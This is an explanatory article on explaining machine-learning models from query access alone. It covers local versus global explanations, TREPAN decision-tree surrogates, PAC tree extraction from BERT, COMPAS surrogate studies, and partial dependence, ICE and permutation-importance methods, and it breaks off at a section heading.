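# Local and global explanations of AI models, and how to compute each from queries alone

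## Explaining one output, explaining a whole model, and what queries can reveal

People who build, use or depend on AI often want to know why a model produces the outputs it does. Modern models compute those outputs from millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights, and people can learn almost nothing from reading them. Researchers have therefore developed methods to produce explanations that people can follow. A *local explanation* describes why a model gave one particular output for one particular input, such as why a bank's software refused a particular applicant. A *global explanation* describes how a model behaves over a stated range of inputs, such as everyone who might apply to that bank.

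Many of those who want such an account cannot see the weights. An applicant, a journalist or an academic usually reaches a commercial model through a web page or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another), and can only send it chosen inputs and read the outputs. That ability is *query access*, and an *outsider* is anyone who has it and no other help from the model's provider. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor of an AI system should have at least query access. Queries can test hypothetical cases, they work the same way however the system is built, and the evidence they produce can clearly be attributed to the system. Cen and Alur concede that queries cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

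In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) emphasize what query access lacks. They call it "black-box" access and compare it with three kinds that provide more information. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers the whole system, including its weights. Outside-the-box access supplies context such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

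### A lender with eight possible applicants

Here a model is a function *f* that assigns an output *f*(*x*) to each input *x*. Suppose a lender's software reads three yes/no facts about an applicant. It approves the loan when income is high and either debt is low or there is a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not). There are eight possible kinds of applicant, and if all eight are equally likely, three in eight get the loan.

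| Income | Debt | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Yes | Approve |
| High | Low | No | Approve |
| High | High | Yes | Approve |
| High | High | No | Refuse |
| Low | Low | Yes | Refuse |
| Low | Low | No | Refuse |
| Low | High | Yes | Refuse |
| Low | High | No | Refuse |

Suppose an outsider submits an application with a high income, low debt and no guarantor, then the three applications that differ from it in a single fact. The lender approves the first. Lowering the income or raising the debt leads to a refusal, while adding a guarantor changes nothing. These four queries support the local explanation that the lender approved this applicant because income was high and debt was low, and that the missing guarantor did not matter. The global explanation is the rule itself, and an outsider who knows nothing else about the software needs all eight queries to establish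 it.

The local explanation cannot replace the full rule. "High income and low debt" does not describe every approval, because an applicant with a high income, high debt and a guarantor also gets the loan. The guarantor decides that case, although it had no effect on the approval above.

The rule also does not settle every question about a single case. An applicant with a high income, low debt and a guarantor qualifies in two ways, so raising only the debt or removing only the guarantor would not change the approval. Different methods of local explanation give different answers about whether the low debt was a reason for the approval.

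### Near one input, or over a range

Few real models reduce to an exact rule that fits in a sentence, so an explanation has to approximate. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, imitate neural networks with short sets of logical rules, and they offer a definition that covers both kinds of explanation. Let *A* be some region of the possible inputs and *T* a candidate explanation, itself a function from inputs to outputs. *L*(*T*, *f*, *A*) measures how badly *T* reproduces *f* on *A*, and Ω(*T*) measures how complex *T* is, for instance by counting its rules. Then *T* explains *f* on *A* if

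*L*(*T*, *f*, *A*) ≤ (the lowest error that any candidate can reach on *A*) + ε, and Ω(*T*) ≤ κ,

where ε and κ are limits that somebody has to choose. The explanation is global when *A* is the region that matters for the task, such as all the inputs on which people mean to use the model. It is local when *A* is a ball around one input *x*\*, meaning every input within some distance *r* of it.

In the lender example, let distance be the number of facts that differ between two applications, and let *r* be 1. The ball around the approved applicant holds exactly the four applications that the outsider sent. A *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates a complex one, might approve whenever income is high and debt is low. It matches the lender on all four inputs in the ball and on seven of the eight overall. Its rate of agreement with the lender, called its *fidelity*, is therefore 100% locally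 and 87.5% globally.

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) distinguish fidelity from accuracy in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*. Accuracy measures how well predictions match the truth, while fidelity measures how well they match the outputs of the model under study. If the lender's model rejects people who would have repaid, a perfectly faithful surrogate rejects them too.

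Surrogates with the same fidelity can make different mistakes. The surrogate "approve if income is high" also scores 87.5%, but its one mistake is on a different applicant, the one with high income, high debt and no guarantor. The inequality also doesn't guarantee a good match. Fossemò and colleagues say that fidelity should be high, but their formula only compares *T* with the other candidates. If the only candidates were "always approve" and "always refuse", then "always refuse" would qualify with a fidelity of 62.5%.

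Local explanations are appealing because a complicated relationship can be simple near one input. *Scope of Interpretability*, part of Christoph Molnar's textbook on the subject, gives the example of apartment prices, which may depend on size in a complicated way, though a straight line may fit well within ten square metres of a 100-square-metre apartment. However, local findings do not necessarily hold elsewhere. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the local method LIME, warns that features that matter globally may not matter near a given input, and vice versa.

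Some explanations are not surrogates. An *attribution* divides an output, or a model's behaviour, among the parts of the input. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, this applicant would have been refused if their debt had been high.

### Behaviour is not mechanism

None of this describes what happens inside the model. One program could compute the lender's decisions by testing income, then debt, then the guarantor, while another could look them up in a stored copy of the table. Both programs give the same output for every input, so no number of queries can distinguish them.

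Mechanistic interpretability studies a model's internal workings, using the weights and the intermediate numbers that a network computes. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes its aim as explaining how a model transforms and combines information from layer to layer. Even full access to a model may not identify a single mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several different circuits (parts of a network) that replicated the same behaviour, and several different algorithms that fitted the same network.

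The gap matters in practice for an outsider. Casper and colleagues note that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning that would show up in other cases.

### What an outsider needs besides queries

*Background data* are the inputs that an outsider uses to represent what the model normally receives. When the outsider changes part of an input (a *perturbation*), the replacement values come from these data. The choice of background data directly affects the results. For example, the surrogate "high income and low debt" has a fidelity of 87.5% when the eight applicants are equally likely, but 99% if only one real applicant in a hundred combines a high income, high debt and a guarantor.

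Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues faced this choice in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), where they copied models by querying them. They measured each copy's agreement with the original both on data resembling the training data and on inputs drawn uniformly from everything the model would accept. An outsider seldom has the provider's data and must find or invent a substitute. The substitute may contain unrealistic inputs, and the model's outputs on these may reveal little about how it normally behaves.

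Queries also take time and cost money. Ribeiro and colleagues give timings for a single local explanation with 5,000 samples, each of which requires a query to the model. Those queries would cost $2.50 at the minimum price that Tramèr and colleagues report for Google's prediction service in 2016, $0.50 per 1,000 queries. A model with thirty yes/no inputs has about 1.07 billion possible inputs, and querying all of them at the same price would cost about $537,000. Some people cannot choose queries at all and have only a fixed record of past decisions. Guidotti and colleagues list this limitation among the neglected variants of the problem.

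Comparing *f*(*x*) with *f*(*x*′) makes sense only if *f* hasn't changed between the two queries, which is far from certain for language models. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (particular models as served by particular providers). They flagged 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a specific change, though Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly.

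A model's name does not reliably show whether the model has changed. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, found no dated version identifiers for GPT-6 Luna, one of the models in that study, and so could not exclude an update under the same name. *LLMbench* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing language models, treats its own results as snapshots for the same reason. An outsider can check for changes by resending the original input at intervals during a test. If the answer to that input drifts, a different answer after a perturbation is only weak evidence that the perturbation caused the difference.

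### Labels, scores, probabilities and text

How much each query reveals depends on what the model returns. A label such as "approve" changes only when the applicant crosses the cut-off, so an applicant who drops from comfortably acceptable to barely acceptable gets the same label. A score, which is a number on the provider's own scale, shows that drop, but without the cut-off it doesn't show how close the applicant came to refusal. A probability is on a known scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to recover some models completely.

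Tramèr and colleagues demonstrate this with logistic regression, a standard model that gives each of its *d* inputs a weight. Its output is *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + β)), where *w* holds the weights and β is a constant. Rearranged, this becomes

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + β.

Each query thus supplies one linear equation, and *d* + 1 suitable queries determine all *d* + 1 unknowns, so a logistic regression with three inputs takes four queries. When Tramèr and colleagues had only labels, their attacks on more complicated models (neural networks and regressions with several classes) needed up to 100 times more queries. The copies still matched the originals on over 99% of the input space.

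Free text is the most informative kind of output, but also the hardest to measure. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, normally by drawing it at random from a probability distribution, so each answer is only one random sample. Some interfaces return the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. When they don't, an outsider must estimate them by asking repeatedly, which *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes is less efficient. After 100 repetitions, the estimate for an answer that appears half the time still has a standard error of five percentage points. Casper and colleagues report that the justifications models give tend not to match their actual reasoning, so asking a model for its reasons does not solve the problem.

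Token probabilities can make it much cheaper to check a model for changes. Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of a year of hourly checks on one model at $0.14 with token probabilities, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that read only the text. The cheaper method detected small changes at least as well. Because the probabilities vary between identical requests, they compare averages.

Access to token probabilities is shrinking. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned the top 20 token probabilities, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google withdrew them from Gemini with version 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never supplied them for Claude. Casper and colleagues class these probabilities as grey-box information, but if the interface returns them to any customer, an outsider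 can use them like any other output.

### Inputs that nobody has tried

Suppose an outsider has sent the lender seven of the eight possible applications. Two functions still fit the results, one that approves the eighth applicant and one that refuses. With four applications untried, sixteen functions fit. For a model with a billion possible inputs, the number of functions that fit stays enormous even with a larger query budget. This is why Casper and colleagues state that finitely many queries guarantee nothing about a black-box system without additional assumptions. A global explanation from queries therefore needs a chosen range of inputs and some assumption that the model behaves regularly enough to extend the findings from the tried inputs to the untried ones.

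Such an assumption can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Say the outsider assumes that a higher income, a lower debt or an added guarantor never turns an approval into a refusal. Four queries can then determine the outcome in all eight cases. In the first, the lender refuses an applicant with a low income, low debt and a guarantor, so it must refuse everyone else with a low income, since none of them is better placed. In the other three, it approves a high-income applicant with low debt and no guarantor, approves one with high debt and a guarantor, and refuses one with high debt and no guarantor. Under the assumption, it must also approve a high-income applicant with low debt and a guarantor. But if a quirk in the software causes that applicant to be refused, these four queries will not reveal it. The four-query recovery of a logistic regression has the same weakness, because it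 presupposes that the model *is* a logistic regression.

Without any such assumption, random sampling gives weaker assurance, which *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) quantifies. If a model behaves unusually on a share ε of inputs, the chance that *m* random queries all miss the behaviour is (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). About ln(1/η)/ε queries are therefore enough to see it at least once with probability 1 − η. For behaviour on one input in a thousand and 95% confidence, this is roughly 3,000 queries, and seeing the behaviour once doesn't explain what caused it.

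Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not remove the limit. Srivastava constructs a worst case in which the unusual inputs are so scattered that every new query has the same chance ε of hitting one. Unusual inputs are probably less scattered in real models, and a tester who guesses where failures cluster may find them much sooner, but that guess is also an assumption about regularity.

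The range matters just as much, because ε is a share of the inputs the tester draws, which may differ from those the model receives in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. A driver in a snowy region would face these barely tested conditions on nearly every trip.

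## Four neural networks copied as decision trees

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that explains a neural network globally by querying it and building a surrogate from the answers. The surrogate is a *decision tree*, which sorts inputs by a series of tests. The test at each internal node sends the input down one of two branches, until the input reaches a leaf and receives that leaf's label. TREPAN uses the network only to label inputs, so it doesn't need the weights and works on any classifier (a model that assigns labels).

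### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN first queries the network on its own training examples and records the network's answers as labels. It uses these instead of the true labels because the tree has to copy the network's mistakes too.

It then grows the tree one node at a time. For every node *N* that it could still split, it calculates

*f*(*N*) = reach(*N*) × (1 − fidelity(*N*)),

where reach(*N*) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at *N*, and fidelity(*N*) is the share of those on which the tree already matches the network. The product is the share of all inputs that the tree gets wrong at *N*, and TREPAN splits the node where it is largest. Suppose it is copying the example lender and has already split on income. Half of all applicants arrive at the low-income node, with the label "refuse", and the lender does refuse them all, so the value there is 0.5 × 0 = 0. The other half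 arrive at the high-income node, with the label "approve", which is right for three in four. The value there is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, so TREPAN splits this node next.

At this point an ordinary tree-learning program begins to run short of data, because every split divides the training examples into smaller groups, but TREPAN generates more. Each new input must satisfy the tests on the path to the node, so here TREPAN generates only applicants with a high income. It draws every other feature at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, and the network labels each new input.

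To choose a test, TREPAN looks for an *m-of-n* condition, which holds when at least *m* of its *n* listed conditions hold. It starts from the single condition that best separates the labels, then tries adding others, with or without raising *m*, and keeps the additions that improve the separation. At the lender's high-income node it might start with "debt is low", but some applicants with high debt are approved and others refused. Adding the guarantor gives "at least 1 of {low debt, guarantor}", which separates approvals from refusals perfectly. The finished tree reproduces the lender's whole rule with two internal nodes, whereas a tree with single-feature tests would need three.

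A node becomes a leaf when TREPAN is confident that nearly all the inputs arriving there get the same label. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, derives the number of identically labelled inputs that this takes:

*z*²(1 − ε)/ε,

where ε is the share of exceptions that the user tolerates and *z* depends on the confidence level (1.645 for 95%). With ε at 0.05, the setting from 1995, the answer is 52. Small groups can slip through. If 2% of the inputs at a node have the other label, 52 random draws miss all of them about 35% of the time. TREPAN also stops once the tree reaches a size limit set by the user.

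### Heart disease, DNA and votes in Congress

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks trained for four problems. The first was diagnosing heart disease from 13 facts about a patient. The second was recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, from 57 DNA letters. The third was determining from 64 features whether a piece of DNA codes for a protein, and the fourth was predicting a US House member's party from 15 votes. For each problem they trained ten networks (four for protein coding) on different portions of the data, copied each network, and averaged the results on examples they had held back.

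TREPAN used at least 1,000 inputs, real and generated, to choose each split, and was limited to 15 internal nodes. A full-sized tree therefore needs up to about 15,000 generated inputs for its splits, plus a smaller number for the stopping tests. At the 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the splits would cost up to about $7.50.

| Problem | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of ID2-of-3 tree | Fidelity of TREPAN's tree |
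|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 95.9% |

C4.5 and ID2-of-3 learn trees directly from data, and ID2-of-3 uses m-of-n tests. On all four problems, TREPAN's copy of the network predicted the true labels more accurately than either program's tree, but less accurately than the network itself. Its advantage over the two programs was statistically significant on every problem except promoters.

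The copies also had fewer internal nodes than the other trees, averaging 10 for protein coding compared with 155 for C4.5. But their tests can be long. One protein-coding tree in Craven's thesis has only two tests, but the first checks whether at least 11 of 13 conditions hold and the second whether at least 14 of 28 do. Craven and Shavlik judged how understandable a tree was by counting its nodes and symbols, and did not test whether people could understand it.

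A heart-disease tree in the thesis is easier to follow. It predicts no disease if at least four of ten conditions hold, including being female, having a normal exercise test and having high fasting blood sugar. The last condition is odd, because doctors normally treat high blood sugar as a risk factor. The tree alone doesn't show whether the network also treats it as evidence against disease or whether the copy is wrong. An outsider could find out by submitting the same patients to the network twice, once with high blood sugar and once with normal blood sugar.

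Craven later reran the four problems with more queries (10,000 inputs per node), a revised version of TREPAN and trees of up to 31 internal nodes. Fidelity rose by only 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points and was still lowest for promoters, at 89.1%. Craven's explanation is that the promoter networks give significant weight to many of the 57 DNA letters, which a small tree cannot express.

### What a fidelity figure hides

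The voting trees' predictions differed from their networks' on 4.1% of cases, or about 18 of the 435 representatives. The figure would be the same whether those 18 had nothing in common or all came from one small group for which the tree's prediction always differed from the network's.

One small group that matters to anybody investigating a model is the set of cases it gets wrong, and the published averages are enough to work out how well the trees copied those. All four problems have only two labels, so whenever tree and network disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. On promoters the network was wrong in 9.4% of cases, the tree in 12.4%, and they disagreed in 14.3%. If both were wrong in a share *b* of cases, then

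(9.4 − *b*) + (12.4 − *b*) = 14.3,

which makes *b* 3.75. The tree therefore reproduced only about 40% of the network's mistakes, although its overall fidelity was 85.7%. On heart disease the same calculation gives about 90%. A biologist who used the promoter tree to find out why the network goes wrong would more often than not be looking at a case where the tree gives the correct answer.

Other disagreements are harmless. Craven also copied a network that controlled lifts in a simulated building. The tree chose the same action as the network about 90% of the time, and in most of the exceptions the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally. Craven could see this because the network gave a score for each action, not just a label.

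Two trees can also be equally faithful and give different reasons. Suppose that in an outsider's records of real applicants to the example lender, everyone with low debt has a guarantor and nobody with high debt does. The trees "approve if income is high and debt is low" and "approve if income is high and there is a guarantor" both match the lender on every record. To tell them apart, the outsider has to invent applicants who break the pattern. The lender approves a high earner with low debt and no guarantor, which contradicts the guarantor tree, and a high earner with high debt and a guarantor, which contradicts the debt tree.

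### Where the generated inputs come from

TREPAN routinely generates such combinations, but to do so it relies on the network's training data, which outsiders rarely have. Craven tested a crude substitute, drawing inputs uniformly from everything the model would accept. Fidelity fell considerably on three of six problems because TREPAN used its limited number of nodes on regions that contain few real cases. The drop was largest for networks that diagnosed faults on telephone lines.

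Even with access to the training data, TREPAN can generate poor queries. It draws each feature largely independently of the others, so it can combine values that never occur together. Many features in the telephone data depend on one another, and fidelity there was 89.3% with the generated inputs but over 95% when TREPAN used only the training examples. A collection of complete, real inputs may therefore be more useful to an outsider than accurate statistics about each feature. The inputs do not need labels, since the model supplies them.

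### Choosing the number of queries in advance

Later surrogates include the logical rules of Fossemò and colleagues, models fitted near a single input, and regressions fitted to a language model's choices. For decision trees, the main addition is a guarantee of faithfulness. In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) calculate beforehand how many queries will probably produce a faithful tree. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the tree disagrees with the model on at most a share ε of inputs.

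A tree that disagrees with the model on more than 20% of inputs has less than a 0.8^124 chance, or about one in a trillion, of matching it on 124 random queries. Ozaki and colleagues put the number of possible trees with three tests on 22 yes/no features at 3^22, or about 31 billion. The chance that any tree this inaccurate matches all 124 answers is therefore at most about 3%, so a tree that does match them very probably disagrees with the model on no more than 20% of inputs.

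Their general formula allows the tree to get up to *k* of the *m* queries wrong. With |*H*| as the number of candidate trees, and *m* at least *k*/ε, it requires

*m* ≥ (1/ε) × [ln(|*H*|(*k* + 1)ε^(1−*k*)/δ) + *k*] + *k*.

For ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, this gives 124 queries for three tests and no errors, and 546 for 18 tests and up to 15 errors.

The guarantee assumes that one of the candidate trees reproduces the model exactly, and it covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the queries. It also requires the outsider to draw the whole sample at random. TREPAN generates inputs for particular nodes, which would change the distribution, and Ozaki and colleagues leave combining the two methods to future work. An error rate of 20% is also looser than the worst average in the 1995 experiment. An outsider who already has a finished tree can get the same assurance with far fewer queries by testing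 it on new random inputs. If the tree matches the model on all of 11 such inputs, an error rate above 20% is unlikely, since a tree with a 20% error rate would do so with probability 0.8^11, or about 0.09.

Ozaki and colleagues applied the method to four versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models that fill in a missing word. They gave each model sentences such as "[blank] was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer" and recorded whether it preferred "she" or "he". The trees relied mainly on occupation. The most frequent rules included one that predicted a woman from "nurse", with a frequency of 0.50, and others that predicted a man from "industrialist" (0.18), "footballer" (0.16) and "boxer" (0.12). Blum and colleagues had found similar gender bias in 2023 with a different method.

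Five birth periods, nine places and eight occupations allow only 360 sentences. In six of the sixteen settings that Ozaki and colleagues tried, the formula required more than 360 queries. In those settings, an outsider could have submitted every sentence with fewer queries and without needing a guarantee. The trees also cover only the eight chosen occupations, so they don't show how the models treat people in other jobs, such as teachers.

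### COMPAS, a score known only from records

Sometimes outsiders cannot send queries at all. COMPAS, a score used throughout the US criminal justice system, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending on a scale of 1 to 10. Its owner, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the calculation secret. The news organisation ProPublica obtained past scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, and in 2016 it accused COMPAS of racial bias. According to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, after adjustment for later offences, criminal history, age and gender, Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. A published rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, attributed the accusation to faulty statistics.

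Tan, Caruana and colleagues tried to explain the COMPAS score from the same records in *Distill-and-Compare* (2018). They trained a surrogate to reproduce the scores, and a second model of the same type to predict who had reoffended. Both models add up a separate contribution from each feature. Subtracting the second model's contributions from the first's shows where COMPAS assigns more or less risk than the outcomes support.

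The method worked on scores whose features were known. One was a published formula for judging whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. The surrogate recovered these points exactly and gave zero to everything else. For a Chicago police score, it correctly identified which eight of sixteen listed features the score used.

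On COMPAS, the two models showed similar effects for prior offences but different effects for race and gender. The surrogate's risk estimates were higher for African Americans, and lower for white defendants, than the outcomes supported. They were also too high for women and too low for men. Tan and colleagues caution that the recorded outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination.

The surrogate was also a poor copy. It was typically off by about two points on the ten-point scale, and more flexible models did no better. Adding 3,000 people with known scores reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, which suggested that the error came from missing important features rather than from having too few people.

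Tan and colleagues devised a test for missing features. Suppose COMPAS uses a questionnaire answer that helps predict reoffending, but the records omit it. The surrogate and the outcome model will then tend to make mistakes on the same people, so their errors will be correlated. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for three other scores. The test can detect only missing features that also help predict the outcome.

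Missing features cast doubt on what the surrogate shows about the recorded ones. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) make this objection to Tan and colleagues in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. If age is correlated with unrecorded answers, the surrogate will use age as a proxy for them, and its age curve will be wrong. The data contained none of the 12 items on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse.

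Rudin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of age by looking only at the lowest score at each age. They reasoned that this score should belong to somebody with no criminal history whose other answers add nothing, so only age contributes. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula in which the score falls with age in a straight line, but the lowest scores followed a bent line. On the raw scale behind the general score, they fell by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.033 a year up to about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

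ProPublica's accusation of bias relied on an analysis that sorted defendants into three broad age groups, which hides the differences within each group. Because race and age are correlated in these data, part of the effect of age could have appeared as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the COMPAS score and predicted the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. In a typical comparison, the error was 0.521 without race and 0.506 with it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

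Including race reduced the error in all eight of their comparisons, by 2% to 3%, which fits a weak dependence on race better than none. The conclusion also depends on the assumption, which they could only partly check, that for most ages the records include somebody with the least risky answer to every question. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their account.

The company's replies revealed more that outsiders hadn't known. Rudin and colleagues had found surprisingly little connection between the score and criminal history, but Northpointe pointed out that they had counted charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests. When they counted arrests instead, in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), they found a somewhat clearer pattern. Northpointe also called the formula in its guide an informal description, which Rudin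 and colleagues took as a sign that the effect of age may indeed be nonlinear. Critics often said that COMPAS had 137 inputs, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* said that most of those items assess a defendant's needs and don't affect the risk score. Rudin and colleagues later put the number of inputs to the violent-crime score at no more than 26.

With query access, an outsider could quickly learn how the score varies with age by repeatedly submitting one invented questionnaire and changing only the age. Race would still be harder to test, because it could affect the score through many other answers, and the outsider would need data on how those answers differ between groups.

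## A model of bicycle rentals described by curves and importance scores

An outsider can submit one person's questionnaire repeatedly, changing only the age, and plot the model's output against age. Statisticians call this plot an *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve. Averaging such curves over many people gives a *partial dependence* curve, a global explanation of how the output changes with one feature.

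Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* uses curves and importance scores to describe a model that predicts how many bicycles people will rent each day from Capital Bikeshare, a scheme in Washington, D.C. The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and its inputs describe the weather and the calendar. The curves require only the forest's predictions, so an outsider could produce them.

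### From one day's curve to an average

To draw an ICE curve for temperature, take one day from the records, leave everything else about it unchanged, and query the model at a series of temperatures. If *v* is the temperature submitted and *x*₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ stands for all the other features of day *i*, the curve is *f*(*v*, *x*₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾). Partial dependence averages the curves of *n* background days:

PDⱼ(*v*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *f*(*v*, *x*₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾).

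With *G* different temperatures, this takes *n* × *G* queries. The rental records cover the 731 days of 2011 and 2012, so 20 temperatures take 14,620 queries, which cost $7.31 at the 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000.

In the chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, predicted rentals rise with temperature up to about 20 °C, level off, and drop slightly around 30 °C. They fall as humidity rises above 60%. Predictions are lower for winter, and slightly lower for spring, than for summer and fall.

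To get the seasonal result for winter, Molnar relabels every day in the data as a winter day and leaves its temperature unchanged. The result therefore compares the same days under different season labels, and any effect of the cold itself appears in the temperature curve.

The curves also describe the model's predictions, which may not match how cyclists behave. Predicted rentals stop falling as wind speed rises from 25 to 35 km/h, and Molnar suspects that the forest had too few windy days to learn from. An outsider who did not know this might conclude that cyclists don't mind strong wind.

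For the example lender, with all eight kinds of applicant as background data, the partial dependence of approval on income is 3/4 for a high income and 0 for a low one. The partial dependence on debt is 1/2 for low debt and 1/4 for high debt. The difference is 1/4 because raising the debt turns an approval into a refusal for only one of the four combinations of income and guarantor, a high income with no guarantor. The ICE curves show this drop for those applicants and are flat for all others.

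An outsider usually has only a sample of background data, so the average is an estimate. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance due to sampling falls in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the sample size. With 100 random applicants, the lender's figure of 3/4 would have a standard error of about four percentage points, and with 400, about two. In the paper's simulations, it made little difference whether the background data were the model's own training examples, except that there are usually more of those. This helps outsiders, who may be able to collect a large sample of similar inputs.

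### Ranking features by shuffling them

*Permutation importance* measures how much a model depends on a feature. For temperature, the tester shuffles the recorded temperatures among the days, queries the model on the altered days, and measures how much the prediction error grows. *Permutation Feature Importance*, another chapter of Molnar's book, applies this method to a second model of daily rentals. The most important feature was the number of bicycles rented two days earlier, and the least important was whether the day was a holiday.

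To measure error, the tester must know the true outcomes. A tester can count bicycle rentals afterwards, but an outsider studying a lender rarely knows who repaid, and nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid. The outsider can instead compare the model's outputs on the shuffled inputs with its outputs on the original ones. Importance is the share of labels that change if the model returns labels, and can be the average size of the change if it returns numbers. One shuffle of one feature takes 2*n* queries, and each further shuffle or feature takes another *n*, because the tester can reuse the original outputs.

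Shuffling the lender's income column gives half the applicants, on average, a different income. This changes the decision only for the three quarters who have low debt or a guarantor, so it alters 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 of decisions. Shuffling the debt column also gives half the applicants a different debt level, but this changes the decision only for the quarter with a high income and no guarantor, so it alters 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 of decisions.

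The version without true outcomes is often better for explaining a model. Suppose a lender's model has learned from a coincidence in its training data to favour people born in March. Shuffling birth months would change many decisions but hardly affect accuracy on new applicants, since birth month does not help predict repayment. The error-based score for birth month would therefore be close to zero, even though it determines whether some people get a loan.

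Neither score gives the direction of an effect. Shuffling debt values can show that decisions depend on debt, but not whether more debt helps or hurts.

### Opposite effects that cancel out

Partial dependence does give a direction, but it can miss an effect entirely. Suppose a model of hourly rentals makes these predictions, and working days and days off are equally common:

| Hour | Working day | Day off |
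|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 500 | 100 |
| 1 p.m. | 200 | 600 |
| Average | 350 | 350 |

The partial dependence curve for "working day" is flat at 350, although changing that feature moves every prediction by 400. The two ICE curves show this effect because one rises and the other falls. Shuffling the feature also shows it, because it gives half the hours the wrong value and so changes predictions by 200 on average.

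In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) found much the same pattern in real data. They trained a neural network on 17,333 hours of Capital Bikeshare records and scored each of its ten features in two ways. One score used only the feature's average curve, and the other also counted its interactions (the ways its effect depends on other features). On a logarithmic scale of rentals, "working day" scored 0.090 by its average curve and 0.561 with interactions, which moved it from fifth place to second. The network predicts morning and evening rush-hour peaks on working days but not on days off.

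In Molnar's daily model, the ICE curves for the weather features all have roughly the same shape, so their average is a fair summary. The average is a worse summary for a model of cervical cancer risk that *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* also examines. In that model, the predicted risk rises for most women from their late forties, but it barely changes with age for a few women whose predicted risk is already high when they are young. The curves show that these women differ from the others, but not which of their other features explains the difference.

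*Regional effect methods* search for that feature. They shift each ICE curve so that it averages zero, then measure how widely the curves spread around their common average. They try dividing the background inputs by each of the other features and keep the division that reduces the spread most. They can divide the resulting groups again, and then they draw one average curve per group. In the table above, the shifted curves are 200 above and 200 below zero, so they spread by 200 around a flat average. Dividing by hour reduces the spread to zero and leaves two steep curves that run in opposite directions.

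Once an outsider has computed the ICE curves, searching for a division needs no further queries, because the search only regroups existing answers. It can find only divisions based on features in the background data, and with few inputs it may find one that arose by chance. Testing the division on new inputs would show whether it holds up.

REPID searches for groups separately for each feature, while GADGET looks for one set of groups that several features share. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) finds groups separately for each feature, as REPID does, and builds a new predictive model from regional curves. On the bicycle data, the model has one curve with two commuting peaks for working days and another with a single broad midday peak for days off.

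A model with only one curve per feature predicted rentals less accurately than one that also had surfaces for pairs of features. Regional curves closed 83% of that gap. The paper also tested 25 participants, who answered questions more accurately from regional curves than from heatmaps of the paired features.

### A hot day in January

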